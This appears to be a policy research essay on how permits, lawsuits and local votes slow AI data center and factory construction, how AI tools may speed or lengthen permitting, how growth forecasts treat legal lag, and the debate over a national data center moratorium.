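In the Gulf monarchies, the state or companies close to it control the land, electricity and permits, and residents have little ability to block a project through votes or lawsuits. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could grow to 5 gigawatts. OpenAI and its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

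Even on schedule, the Abu Dhabi project would not be clearly faster than building in a willing American town. Construction of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, and the first part was running about 15 months later. The Abu Dhabi plan allowed up to 19 months from the announcement. The comparison is rough because one period starts at construction and the other at the announcement, but it doesn't suggest a large time saving.

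A company that builds abroad also needs an American export license for advanced AI chips, which it wouldn't need in Texas. In November 2025, six months after the announcement, Washington authorized the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. With their supporting equipment, that many chips use roughly 70 megawatts, about a third of the first phase's capacity. The Commerce Department can refuse a license or attach conditions, and a company has little chance of overturning its decision in court.

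Data centers in the Gulf also risk being attacked in a war. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its data centers in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain.

| Option | Legal steps removed | What remains or replaces them | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLM land | Zoning vote, perhaps; purchase from private owners | NEPA, federal land permit, appeals, state permits | None so far at Townsite |
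| Energy Department sites | Same | Competition for a lease, NEPA, contamination | None visible by late 2026 |
| UK AI Growth Zones | None outright | Planning permission and lawsuits | Unknown, and mostly in the wait for a grid connection |
| Special compute zones, freedom cities | Whatever Congress waives | An act of Congress | Unknown, because none exists |
| The Gulf | Zoning votes and most lawsuits | US export license, risk of war | Little or none compared with a willing town in Texas |

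Building abroad works better for data centers than for other parts of a production ramp, because data centers can send their output back by cable. A company could also make transformers in a friendlier country, but it would have to ship them back through customs and ports, and it can't move a power line abroad.

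## Whether AI would shorten or lengthen legal processes

AI could change how long legal processes take, because officials, developers and opponents spend much of that time reading and writing documents.

AI can speed up drafting a study, searching earlier decisions, modeling effects such as noise or air pollution, and checking whether an application is complete. It can't speed up a comment period set by law, a hearing, a court's calendar, an election or seasonal fieldwork. Biologists usually survey for desert tortoises in spring and fall, when the animals are most active. The solar farm developer in the earlier example could therefore lose months by missing the spring survey, however quickly software writes up the results. Faster drafting also doesn't shorten the process if staff can write the chapter while they wait for survey results.

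### Tools for drafting and sorting

The most developed American tools belong to PermitAI, which the Energy Department funds at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). They draw on a collection of past NEPA documents that has grown from about 28,000 to more than 140,000 and covers some 60,000 projects. Two of the tools search the collection and answer questions about it. Others sort public comments, draft sections of studies and list open comment periods. About 750 people have tested the tools, according to PNNL's *PermitAI*.

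England has two AI planning tools, both developed with Google. Extract turns old maps and handwritten records into usable data, and Inside Housing's *Government will roll out new Google-powered AI tool* gives its trial results. The other, a prototype, summarizes applications for home extensions and suggests an initial assessment, which a planning officer must approve. Three councils are testing it, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*.

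| Tool | Task | Reported gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA | Research in past NEPA documents | About 50% more efficient | PNNL's beta test |
| CommentNEPA | Sorting and summarizing comments | 94% less time | PNNL's average over ten or more real cases |
| AI coding agents | Drafting sections of impact statements | Up to about 15% less time | Estimate by 19 experts |
| Extract | Digitizing planning records | 3 minutes each instead of 1–2 hours | Trials in three councils |
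| English planning prototype | Deciding on home extensions | 4 weeks instead of 8 | Government target |

None of these figures comes from an independent evaluation, and the largest gains are on narrow tasks. The English target also leaves little room for further gains, because councils generally have to give neighbors 21 days to comment.

The 15% estimate comes with the most detailed test. *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, gave AI agents 102 tasks based on published impact statements. Each task was to write one section, averaging about 1,300 words, from about six source documents. The agents took 8 to 14 minutes on average. AI models then graded the drafts from 1 to 5 against expert-written rubrics. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 4.54 for clarity but only 3.47 for accuracy. Experts who checked 25 of the tasks gave its drafts 4.10 overall, but they saw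 only the draft the AI judges had scored highest for each task.

An agent finishes in minutes but saves an expert only one to five hours per subsection, probably because someone still has to check the facts. The agents ran on 2025 models, and companies have since released stronger ones, so 15% may understate what current tools can do. OpenAI (2026), which helped design the test and supplied one of the agents, expects the average approval time to fall "from months to weeks". Faster drafting alone could not achieve that. The test supplied the relevant documents and left out the discretion involved in real permitting, and its grades did not fully capture whether a draft would survive a lawsuit. PNNL also blames long reviews on incomplete applications, which AI could help catch, and on agencies' lack of money and staff, which depends on funding from Congress.

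### Nuclear licenses and grid studies

There is less evidence on AI-drafted nuclear applications. In July 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool to assemble the engineering and safety reports that reactor developers submit for permits and licenses, but they reported no measured savings. Six of the 102 drafting tasks came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but they covered environmental review rather than the safety case, where a factual error matters most. Faster licensing would also have limited effect if construction takes twice as long as licensing, as it did at Vogtle.

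Grid-connection studies are easier to automate because they consist largely of repeated simulations. MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, reported in 2025 that software took 10 days to reproduce a study that had originally taken nearly two years, with largely similar results. The software is a grid simulation and optimization tool, not a chatbot. The comparison probably overstates the time saved, since the original study included time for collecting data and talking to developers, and the repeat started with the data ready.

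BAAJA requires FERC to write rules on the use of automation in these studies, according to National Law Review. R Street Institute's *Democratic bill mandates FERC interconnection reforms to bring new resources online faster* describes an earlier House bill that would have made FERC require grid operators to adopt advanced computing, automation and standard study criteria.

Calculation accounts for only part of the wait. Under a 2023 federal rule, grid operators study projects in groups, with 150 days for the first study and 150 for a restudy. Developers often withdraw when they learn how much they must pay for grid upgrades, and each withdrawal can change the costs for everyone else and force a new study, according to S&P Global's *FERC approves 'historic' rule to clear backlog of US generation projects*. Automation would make each restudy faster. BAAJA could make some restudies unnecessary,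 because grid operators will have to publish planned connection points with fixed fees per megawatt, and developers who know the price in advance have less reason to withdraw.

AI could also lengthen the grid interconnection queues, because it makes speculative applications cheaper to prepare. National Law Review's *Senate Proposal Would Mandate New "Connect and Manage" Approach to Grid Interconnections* (2026) reports that grid operators already blame part of the delay on projects that nobody will build.

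### A 24-month review

Suppose a review takes 24 months, of which drafting and similar desk work take 60%, or 14.4 months. The other 9.6 months are waits. If AI makes the desk work $k$ times faster and objections multiply the waits by $w$, the review takes

$$T = \frac{14.4}{k} + 9.6\,w$$

With a tenfold speedup and unchanged waits, $T$ is 1.4 + 9.6, or about 11 months. Waits make up 87% of that total, so even instant drafting would save only another month and a half. If objections become easier to file and double the waits, the review takes about 21 months and most of the time saved is lost.

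| Desk work | Waits unchanged | Waits doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 months | 34 months |
| 15% less time | 22 months | 31 months |
| Ten times faster | 11 months | 21 months |

With a tenfold speedup, the waits would have to grow to 2.35 times their current length before the review took longer than it does now. With the 15% saving that the experts estimated, they would have to grow by only about 23%. So if objectors' tools improve sooner than agencies' tools, reviews could get longer before they get shorter.

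The 60% share is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for real reviews. The formula also assumes desk work and waits happen one after the other, so it overstates the saving where they overlap.

If waits doubled, the extra time would have to come from slower reading and answering of comments, more hearings or a longer queue for a judge. A 75-day comment period lasts 75 days whether 10 people write in or 10,000. BAAJA partly protects federal reviews by requiring the developer's consent to extend a study beyond its deadline, although an agency with too many comments might then write a weaker study instead of a later one. Many state and local processes have no such limit, so a doubling is more plausible there.

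### The growth in objections

Most of the evidence that AI is adding to officials' work comes from Britain. The head of an association of council lawyers says complaints to local councils used to run to about two pages and are now around ten times longer (Guardian report, quoted in Media Drum World's *AI clog*, 2026). The longest she knew of was 200 pages. The complaints include planning objections, and some cite foreign laws or nonexistent cases. Councils get no extra money to deal with them.

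Her figure is an impression, and the available counts have grown more slowly. Transport for London received 4,769 freedom of information requests in the year to spring 2026, a record but only 5% above the previous peak. People may be writing much longer documents but not many more of them, a problem that summarizing software can partly solve.

Companies now sell tools for planning objections. One British service, Objector, offered in 2025 to find grounds for opposing an application and write the letter for £45. *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) describes AI-assisted submissions as almost always extremely long and containing factual errors. Neighbors who would once have signed one letter can now each send their own version, so officials receive more letters but not necessarily more arguments.

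Courts may be seeing a similar rise. British employment tribunals received 14,000 individual claims between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, and had 70,000 open cases at the end of June. Employers blame chatbots for some of the increase, but the figures don't show how many claimants used one, and more dismissals would also produce more claims. In the United States, the clearest evidence that people use AI in filings is the mistakes judges keep finding. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin's database had collected several hundred court decisions about AI-invented material, many of them American. It counts errors that judges noticed, so it can't show how fast AI-assisted filings are growing.

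American agencies are also receiving more comments on environmental reviews, and commenters now use generative AI, according to *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), a paper on using AI to process comments. The paper doesn't measure either trend. It warns that an agency whose software misreads or ignores a comment risks a lawsuit.

TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* lists word limits, fixed forms and AI summaries as ways agencies can limit the extra work. Since September 2026 Britain's Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals and examines large projects, has required people who use AI to explain how they used it and what they checked. In cases about nationally significant infrastructure, it can reject a submission that lacks this explanation. Information requests are harder to refuse. Britain's regulator treats a request written by AI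 like any other, though authorities can refuse some requests that are nearly identical or part of an organized campaign.

### Applicants or objectors

Applicants may gain more than objectors from AI that makes arguments easier to produce, because they do most of the writing. A developer's consultants can use AI to compare a draft with thousands of earlier studies and fill gaps that a court might notice. In the earlier example, a month-long bird study was not worth doing to avoid a 2% chance of losing 24 months, but it would be if AI cut the work to three days. Developers can also pay for expert checking, which the weak accuracy scores suggest is scarce. Objectors gain little from volume alone. Haycock notes that 100 poor arguments are unlikely to carry much weight, although a single good point can affect a decision.

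AI could also help objectors, who need to find only one serious flaw, while the applicant has to get the whole document right. Reading a 3,000-page impact statement used to take a lawyer weeks, and few residents could pay for that. AI makes such a search affordable, and applicants who rely on AI drafts without checking them will leave more flaws to find. A BAAJA rule meant to reduce lawsuits could also increase comments. Opponents generally can't bring a NEPA suit over an issue they didn't raise in a comment, so a group can use AI to raise every issue it can think of and keep its right to sue over any of them.

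Which side gains from AI depends largely on whether a project stops while an objection is pending. Under BAAJA, a developer can keep building while an agency corrects a faulty NEPA study, so a good objection may change the study without delaying the project. In a state court that can cancel a permit, as happened at Casa Diablo IV, one well-founded argument can delay a project by years. AI that helps opponents find such arguments would probably lengthen state cases more than federal ones.

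The length of the process also depends on whether officials may use AI to read AI-written comments. If PNNL's 94% figure is accurate, the same staff could sort about 17 times as many comments, though they would still have to answer the substantive ones. The Planning Inspectorate lets councils and applicants summarize comments with AI but requires them to supply the originals. Courts have not settled how far an American agency can rely on such a summary.

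Federal staff are the main testers of PermitAI so far, according to Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting*. The group thinks a public version could help people find past decisions and open comment periods. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes plans to extend the search functions to companies and the public. General-purpose chatbots already give objectors much of the same help.

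Governments can discourage frivolous applications more easily than frivolous objections. The 2023 grid rule requires larger deposits from developers and penalizes those who withdraw, which makes speculative requests expensive even if AI writes them for free. A similar charge on public comments would silence people with little money, including some with good arguments.

Better documents matter least where voters or elected councils decide, because those voters and councils can refuse a project without finding a legal flaw in the application. AI could help both sides campaign, but it would not make the election happen sooner.

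## How forecasts of AI-driven industrial growth treat law

Forecasters who expect an industrial explosion mostly leave legal friction out of their calculations. Some mention that regulation could slow growth but don't estimate by how much, and others assume that governments will remove it. Leaving it out is reasonable when calculating how fast machines could copy themselves, but not when predicting how fast the economy would grow under actual law. That growth rate depends mainly on whether every new factory has to wait for permission or the economy as a whole waits once.

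### What each forecast assumes

Forethought estimates a first doubling time of about a year from two rough calculations. The first uses American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its own capital each year. Machines that only made more machines would therefore double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one. The second assumes a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labor for design and planning brings it back to about one.

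Neither calculation includes permits. Law enters only indirectly, through a comparison with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers doubled about every two years under ordinary legal conditions. An appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years" for the first doubling.

Binder uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and machines each industry uses. He calculates that if robots did all the work and companies reinvested everything they produced, the industries could grow together fast enough to double roughly every year, but no faster. He accepts that regulation will slow deployment but argues that it can't prevent it, because factories would move to a more permissive state or country.

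Part 1 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that today's capital figures already include some cost of waiting, but at today's interest rates. At 5% a year, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of a factory. In an economy that doubles every year, the same money could have grown fourfold in those two years, so the same legal delay would cost far more. Part 3 estimates doubling times of four to eight months, but the construction times behind it leave out all regulatory and administrative time and include only physical limits, such as the time concrete takes to harden.

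Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, presents yearly doubling as holding even under "heavy regulation". Part 1's own figures support this only if the law delays new buildings by about a year or less. Someone who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, partly because of how the analyses treat law.

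In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, the United States and China both create special economic zones where AI systems can build a robot economy without the usual red tape. Companies convert car factories and expect to make a million robots a month by mid-2028. In one of the two endings, robots have filled the zones by early 2030. The scenario therefore assumes that rivalry between the two governments removes most legal friction within months. Removing it in the United States would probably take an act of Congress.

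Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, treated law as something the government should change. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he called for broad deregulation of power projects, arguing that permitting, utility regulation and NEPA can stretch projects that should take a few years to a decade or more. That describes a power line like SunZia much better than a typical project, and BAAJA has since made some of the changes he wanted. He also expected society to resist the spread of robot factories. He thought an industrial explosion would occur wherever governments removed the barriers, and that military competition might force them to do so.

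Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI were more cautious. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), they asked whether AI could raise world economic growth above 30% a year, a rate at which output doubles in about 2.6 years. They examined nine objections, including regulation, and found most unlikely to be decisive. But they concluded that high confidence in such growth was unwarranted, and named the strength of the regulatory response as one of the main open questions. Their threshold is hard to compare with Binder's result because he measures physical output and they measure GDP. The economist Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP is not really a quantity, since new goods keep changing what it measures.

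The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent skeptics, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades because organizations adapt more slowly than technology improves. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganize work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules to slow AI further where mistakes are dangerous, and they mostly approve. They also point out that law can speed up adoption, as when Congress made electronic signatures valid in 2000.

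Binder responds to this kind of argument by saying that slow adoption would delay the explosion by a few years at worst. He adds that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such comparisons misleading, because many people who have tried AI use it very little. The deeper disagreement is about how often the delay occurs. Binder's reply works if the economy adapts once and then grows freely, but if every new kind of factory needs its own adjustment and approvals, the delays lower the growth rate.

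### A lag on every generation

A small model shows the size of the difference. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the existing stock of machines, $K$, produces new machines at a rate $a$ per year, and companies reinvest everything. New machines can't start work until a legal lag of $L$ years has passed. The machines that start work today are therefore the ones that the smaller stock of $L$ years ago produced:

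$$\frac{dK}{dt} = a\,K(t-L)$$

If the stock grows steadily at a rate $g$, it was smaller by a factor of $e^{-gL}$ when those machines were made, which gives

$$g = a\,e^{-gL}$$

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a toy model of this kind for construction lags. Machines that could double in a year without a lag have $a = 0.693$. With a two-year lag, $g = 0.347$ solves $g = ae^{-2g}$, because $e^{-0.693}$ is one half, so the stock doubles every two years. The lag adds one year to the doubling time instead of two because existing machines keep producing during the lag.

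| Legal lag on every generation | Doubling time if machines could double in 12 months | Doubling time if machines could double in 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 7 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 14 months |
| 4.5 years | 35 months | 22 months |

BAAJA sets a two-year limit for an environmental impact statement, and critics of NEPA still quote the old average of 4.5 years. With a 4.5-year lag, the economy in the first column would grow about 27% a year, slightly below Epoch's threshold for explosive growth. That is still far faster than any large economy grows today, so even very slow permitting would not hold growth to ordinary rates if robots could copy themselves in a year.

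A one-time delay has a much smaller effect than one that recurs with every doubling. An economy that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold in ten years. If it waits two years before it starts growing, it grows 256-fold and reaches any given size two years late. If every doubling takes two years instead of one, it grows only 32-fold and falls further behind each year.

The table also shows that better technology can't make up for a long lag. With a 4.5-year lag, machines that copy themselves three times as fast cut the doubling time only from 35 months to 22. Forethought thinks doublings could eventually take days or weeks, based on how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply. In the model, a two-year lag would lengthen a one-week doubling time to more than five months.

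### Where the model exaggerates

Laws would delay some kinds of capital more than others, since factories and power lines need permits and machine tools usually don't. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* separates structures from equipment and finds that a two-year lag on structures alone lengthens the doubling time from about 10.5 months to 17. Applying the same lag to all capital in the small model would give about 22 months.

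The cost of a delay also depends on how much money is tied up. Binder counts only about half of a factory's construction time as lag, because builders commit the materials gradually. A developer waiting for a permit may have spent little beyond the cost of the land and the application, and can invest the rest of its money elsewhere, while a finished plant waiting for a grid connection ties up the full investment.

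Developers could avoid much of the permitting lag by applying early. But in an economy that doubles every year, two years from now they would need permits for four times as much construction. Officials would receive applications for plants that nobody could yet build or pay for, and would have trouble telling these from speculative requests, a problem that already affects grid connections in Texas. Developers also can't apply for a factory that AI hasn't designed yet.

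Law can also slow growth without making companies wait for permits. Binder's main estimates assume that plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization. At the hours American plants actually work, his estimated doubling time rises from about 10.5 months to 1.2 years. A permit that limited a plant's operating hours or nighttime noise would reduce the gain from running around the clock, however quickly officials issued it.

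Part 2 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains that today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal to switch to rapid growth at once. Electricity generation is the slowest part of the transition and the most exposed to legal friction. Binder estimates that it would take about four years to double and another two to double again. His calculation has an imaginary planner assign each industry's output, without accounting for the permission needed to build power lines. A line across several states could take more than four years, even now that FERC can approve lines that states reject.

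### Bulk approval

A government can turn a recurring delay into a single one by approving many plants together. Suppose officials spend two years studying a standard robot factory design and a large zone, then let companies build there without further review. The first factory opens two years late, but the review doesn't delay later copies.

Governments already approve projects in bulk on a small scale, as with the Army Corps of Engineers' general permits and Europe's acceleration areas for wind farms. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* would extend bulk approval to an entire robot economy. BAAJA mostly keeps separate reviews and sets deadlines to shorten them, so a company that builds ten plants on federal land could still need ten reviews. Its exemptions for upgrades along existing routes are closer to bulk approval.

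But exponential growth would fill a zone quickly. If the first factory needs 80 acres and the area doubles every year, the factories would cover about 82,000 acres after ten years, more than the wartime site at Oak Ridge. They would fill a zone the size of Hanford, 430,000 acres, during the thirteenth year. A second zone of that size would last only one more year. Governments would have to approve ever larger areas, or write a rule for a type of factory that applies wherever it is built.

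The legal basis for bulk approval would also weaken as the number of projects grew. Officials can exempt a class of projects because each has little effect, and perhaps because there are few of them, but a thousand identical factories might together drain a river that one factory would hardly affect. Redesigned factories might also need new approval, as substantially modified robots do in the EU. Redesigns could be frequent, since Forethought expects robots to become cheaper to make with experience, enough to double the growth rate after their number has doubled one to five times.

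Some legal friction can't easily be reduced to a one-time delay, because voters want to decide on each project. Some towns now require a public vote on each new data center. If towns did the same for robot factories, every new site would have to wait for a vote, even after the federal government had approved the design.

### Whether authoritarian states would have an advantage

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. An authoritarian country might lose the race to build the most capable AI and still achieve industrial dominance.

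In the model, suppose two countries have machines that could double in number each year without approval delays. Each new generation waits two years for approval in the democracy and six months in the authoritarian state, so their economies double every 24 and 16 months, respectively. Even if the democracy starts two years earlier, the authoritarian state overtakes it a little under four years after starting.

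An authoritarian government might also find it easier to hold down consumption. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares two countries of equal size, one that reinvests everything and one that reinvests half. After two years the first has about twice the production of the second. Voters would probably want some of the new wealth sooner than a planner would release it.

But China's record supports only part of the claim. Its fast approval of long power lines would be a great advantage in an industrial explosion. Beijing has stopped projects abruptly, though, as it did with inland reactors, and a ruling party might halt autonomous factories if they seemed to threaten its control. It is unclear whether the Gulf states have built data centers faster than Texas.

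Older research on Chinese growth also gives reasons for doubt. Pritchett and Summers (2013) argued that authoritarian rule and officials' wide discretion over businesses made a slowdown more likely. China's official growth rate has since fallen from nearly 8% to around 5%, though that doesn't show their explanation was right. Brandt and Rawski, in *China's Great Boom as a Historical Process*, describe a long-running tension between political control and economic progress, with officials' power resting on networks of patronage. These studies concern an economy that depends on human workers and private initiative. If AI ran the factories, patronage might do less damage, or officials might allocate robots through the same networks.

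The usual reply to Davidson and MacAskill's argument is that democracies would change their laws because the gains would be so large. Binder similarly argues that if a country refused the technology, the temptation to accept it "would never fade", because a rival that accepted it would be vastly richer within a few years.

Democracies have sometimes changed their laws very quickly. Congress gave Roosevelt sweeping powers over materials within four months of Pearl Harbor, and Germany passed its LNG law about three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. But in both cases, inaction would have meant an immediate and obvious loss. BAAJA took much longer, even though its supporters said investment was waiting for it. The prospect of growth also didn't persuade the towns that voted against data centers in 2026, because most of the gains would have gone to people elsewhere.

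A late reform would still help a great deal. If the democracy in the example cut its lag from two years to six months after three years of slower growth, its economy would end up about 1.7 times smaller than if it had reformed at the start, but that ratio would then stay constant instead of growing. Whether the democracy could safely wait three years depends as much on military conditions as on economic ones.

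Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that, if all countries follow the same accelerating growth curve, the largest economy or trading bloc pulls ahead. Different legal lags would put countries on different curves, so a smaller country with quick approvals could overtake a larger one. Companies would also cross borders, and according to the same essay, other countries would copy the leader's technology unless the leader made a large effort to stop them. Copying would help a democracy that had fallen behind in robots, but it would not shorten the wait for a site.

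The author also expects most manufacturing after the arrival of human-level AI to take place outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. American AI might then direct plants in Germany under German permits, so a lead in AI would not determine which country's law governed the industrial buildout. A government that wanted the factories on its own soil would have to compete on approvals with other countries, including other democracies.

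## Whether legal delay makes AI development safer

Forecasts of an industrial explosion count permits and lawsuits as a cost. Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control, or help someone build weapons, count the same delay as a benefit. They reason as follows:

1. More capable AI needs more computing power, and an industrial explosion would also need factories and robots.
2. All of these need sites and electricity, so permits, lawsuits and local votes slow their growth.
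3. Slower growth postpones dangerous capabilities.
4. Safety researchers and governments use the extra time to prepare.

Two more claims don't depend on how long the delay lasts. Permits give people outside the industry a say, and a large data center is easier to find and shut down than software.

Politicians have criticized the fourth step in particular. "A pause is fine — but then what?" former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel asked in Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). New York has paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. The governor's order told the state's environmental department to work out new rules in the meantime, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. That department can study water and emissions but has no role in making AI models safe.

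### How much time a delay would buy

Software progress needs no permit, and better software lets developers get more from the chips they already have. If computing power grows by a factor $c$ each year and software efficiency by a factor $s$, the time to reach $M$ times today's effective computing power is

$$T = \frac{\ln M}{\ln(c \times s)}$$

Suppose $c$ is 4 and $s$ is 3, close to Epoch AI's estimates for large training runs in recent years. A thousandfold increase then takes about 2.8 years. If legal friction cut $c$ to 2, it would take 3.9 years, or 13 months longer. Even if the law stopped all growth in computing power, software progress alone would produce the same increase in 6.3 years. The formula overstates what software progress can achieve alone, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But it also ignores the possibility that AI will speed up software research.

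Actual restrictions would slow the growth of computing power far less than this. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but defends data centers against environmental criticism, cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, assuming nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. A LessWrong post, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, includes a guess that a one-year national freeze might delay the most advanced AI by months, since existing data centers would keep running. Both figures are rough.

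Masley adds that scarcity would mostly raise prices for ordinary users and have little effect on training new models. Other opponents of a moratorium disagree. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, predicts that a construction ban would crash the AI market and pause progress, and Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, equate pausing data centers with pausing AI. Both views could be right at different stages of a long ban. Companies could protect their training runs for some months, but investors pay for those runs because they expect sales to grow, and sales can't grow for long without new data centers.

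### What the delay falls on

Legal friction would help safety most if it slowed risky AI more than other construction, but it now does roughly the opposite. By the estimates given earlier, the law delays a data center in a willing county by a year at most and a power line across several states by one to ten years. A company that can't wait for the line can install gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, so the delay can make AI more polluting without slowing it much. Slow power lines eventually limit AI, but they also limit homes and other factories, which AI companies can usually outbid for electricity. Nat Purser of the policy group Public Knowledge writes in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the same resistance to local construction has worsened the housing shortage and blocked clean energy.

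Rules about wetlands or noise also apply regardless of what a data center does. They might stop a video-streaming site beside a marsh but allow a desert site that trains the world's most capable model. Masley estimates that this kind of training happens at about a dozen campuses, and knows of none that opponents have blocked. He also cites a Heatmap poll in which very few opponents of data centers who explained their views in their own words gave reasons related to catastrophic AI risk. The safety argument is weaker still for factories. Those that make servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition, according to a Wired article quoted in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

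Supporters reply that a construction permit is one of the few things about AI that the public can refuse. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage for winning democratic control over the technology. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), also in Jacobin, calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that leaves the harder work of oversight undone. The second article is more convincing about local permits, because a county can demand quieter fans in return for approval but has no staff to judge whether a model is dangerous.

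Restrictions can also push construction into places with less oversight. Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and Asterisk reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to neighboring countries. After withdrawing a project in Matthews, North Carolina, a developer proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away. The 25-megawatt caps that many towns adopted in November could also lead companies to split a one-gigawatt campus into 40 sites, and Masley warns that scattered computing is harder to monitor. American regulators can't inspect a building in Malaysia, although large campuses are visible from space wherever companies build them.

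AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that the federal government should stop data center construction everywhere because developers move to districts with weaker protections.

### A brake that governments can release

Governments would be most tempted to waive permits when a rival seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, as in *AI 2027*, and that might also be the most dangerous time to speed up.

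Existing law makes it hard for the government to override legal delays, because no emergency statute clearly overrides zoning and courts can limit the use of other emergency statutes. But the Michigan coal plant kept running for more than a year before a court ruled on its case, and AI can change a lot in that time. Congress could also pass a new law, as Germany's parliament did for gas terminals.

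Ending a pause suddenly could be worse than never pausing. A commenter on the LessWrong post warns of an "overhang", in which developers keep improving their methods during a pause and then make a sudden jump when more chips arrive. According to the post, companies would probably spend a freeze building energy infrastructure to be ready when construction resumes. The value of the pause would then depend on how much safety work people did during it.

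### The national moratorium bill

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, called for a national moratorium in October 2025. One of its directors told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea without considering it. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the moratorium late that year and announced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on 25 March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, according to her House office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

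The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or racks that draw at least 20 kilowatts each. Asterisk objects that many ordinary cloud data centers fit that description.

The ban would last until Congress passed laws that:

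- require the government to approve AI products before release;
- prevent job losses and share the wealth that AI creates;
- keep new data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment;
- let affected communities reject them;
- end subsidies for them and guarantee union jobs.

Only the rule on product approval deals with dangerous AI directly. One of the laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. These conditions would pressure Congress but not bind it, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

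The bill would ban exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws, to keep companies from moving abroad. Almost no country has such laws, so the ban would cut off allies as well as rivals. Masley thinks a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, unlike state and local bans. The controls would work only until other countries could make enough advanced chips themselves.

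Support for a moratorium on AI data centers has grown since the bill appeared. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that in March most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, and that the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that it would be a "surrender flag" to China. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that after the November elections Hawley, a Republican senator, called for a moratorium before his party loses its majority. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a similar appeal on 17 November by a group that included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee.

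Even so, the bill is unlikely to become law soon, because President Trump could veto it. Many politicians who criticize data centers want them to pay their own costs but don't want to stop their construction. Sanders has also asked AI companies to stop building machines that humans can't control. When Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about that idea, none endorsed it.

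### Pause advocates and local opponents

Opponents of data centers outnumber people who want to pause AI. About 200 people attended a March 2026 protest in San Francisco that Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Hundreds had attended a single planning meeting about a data center in Howell Township, Michigan.

Some pause advocates therefore want an alliance. Organizers of the San Francisco march were pleased to have Sanders on their side. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* argues that a moratorium isn't good policy but that parts of one are tolerable as a way to strengthen the opposition to AI. A reader of the Asterisk article argued that the bill introduces people worried about jobs and the environment to the larger risks of AI.

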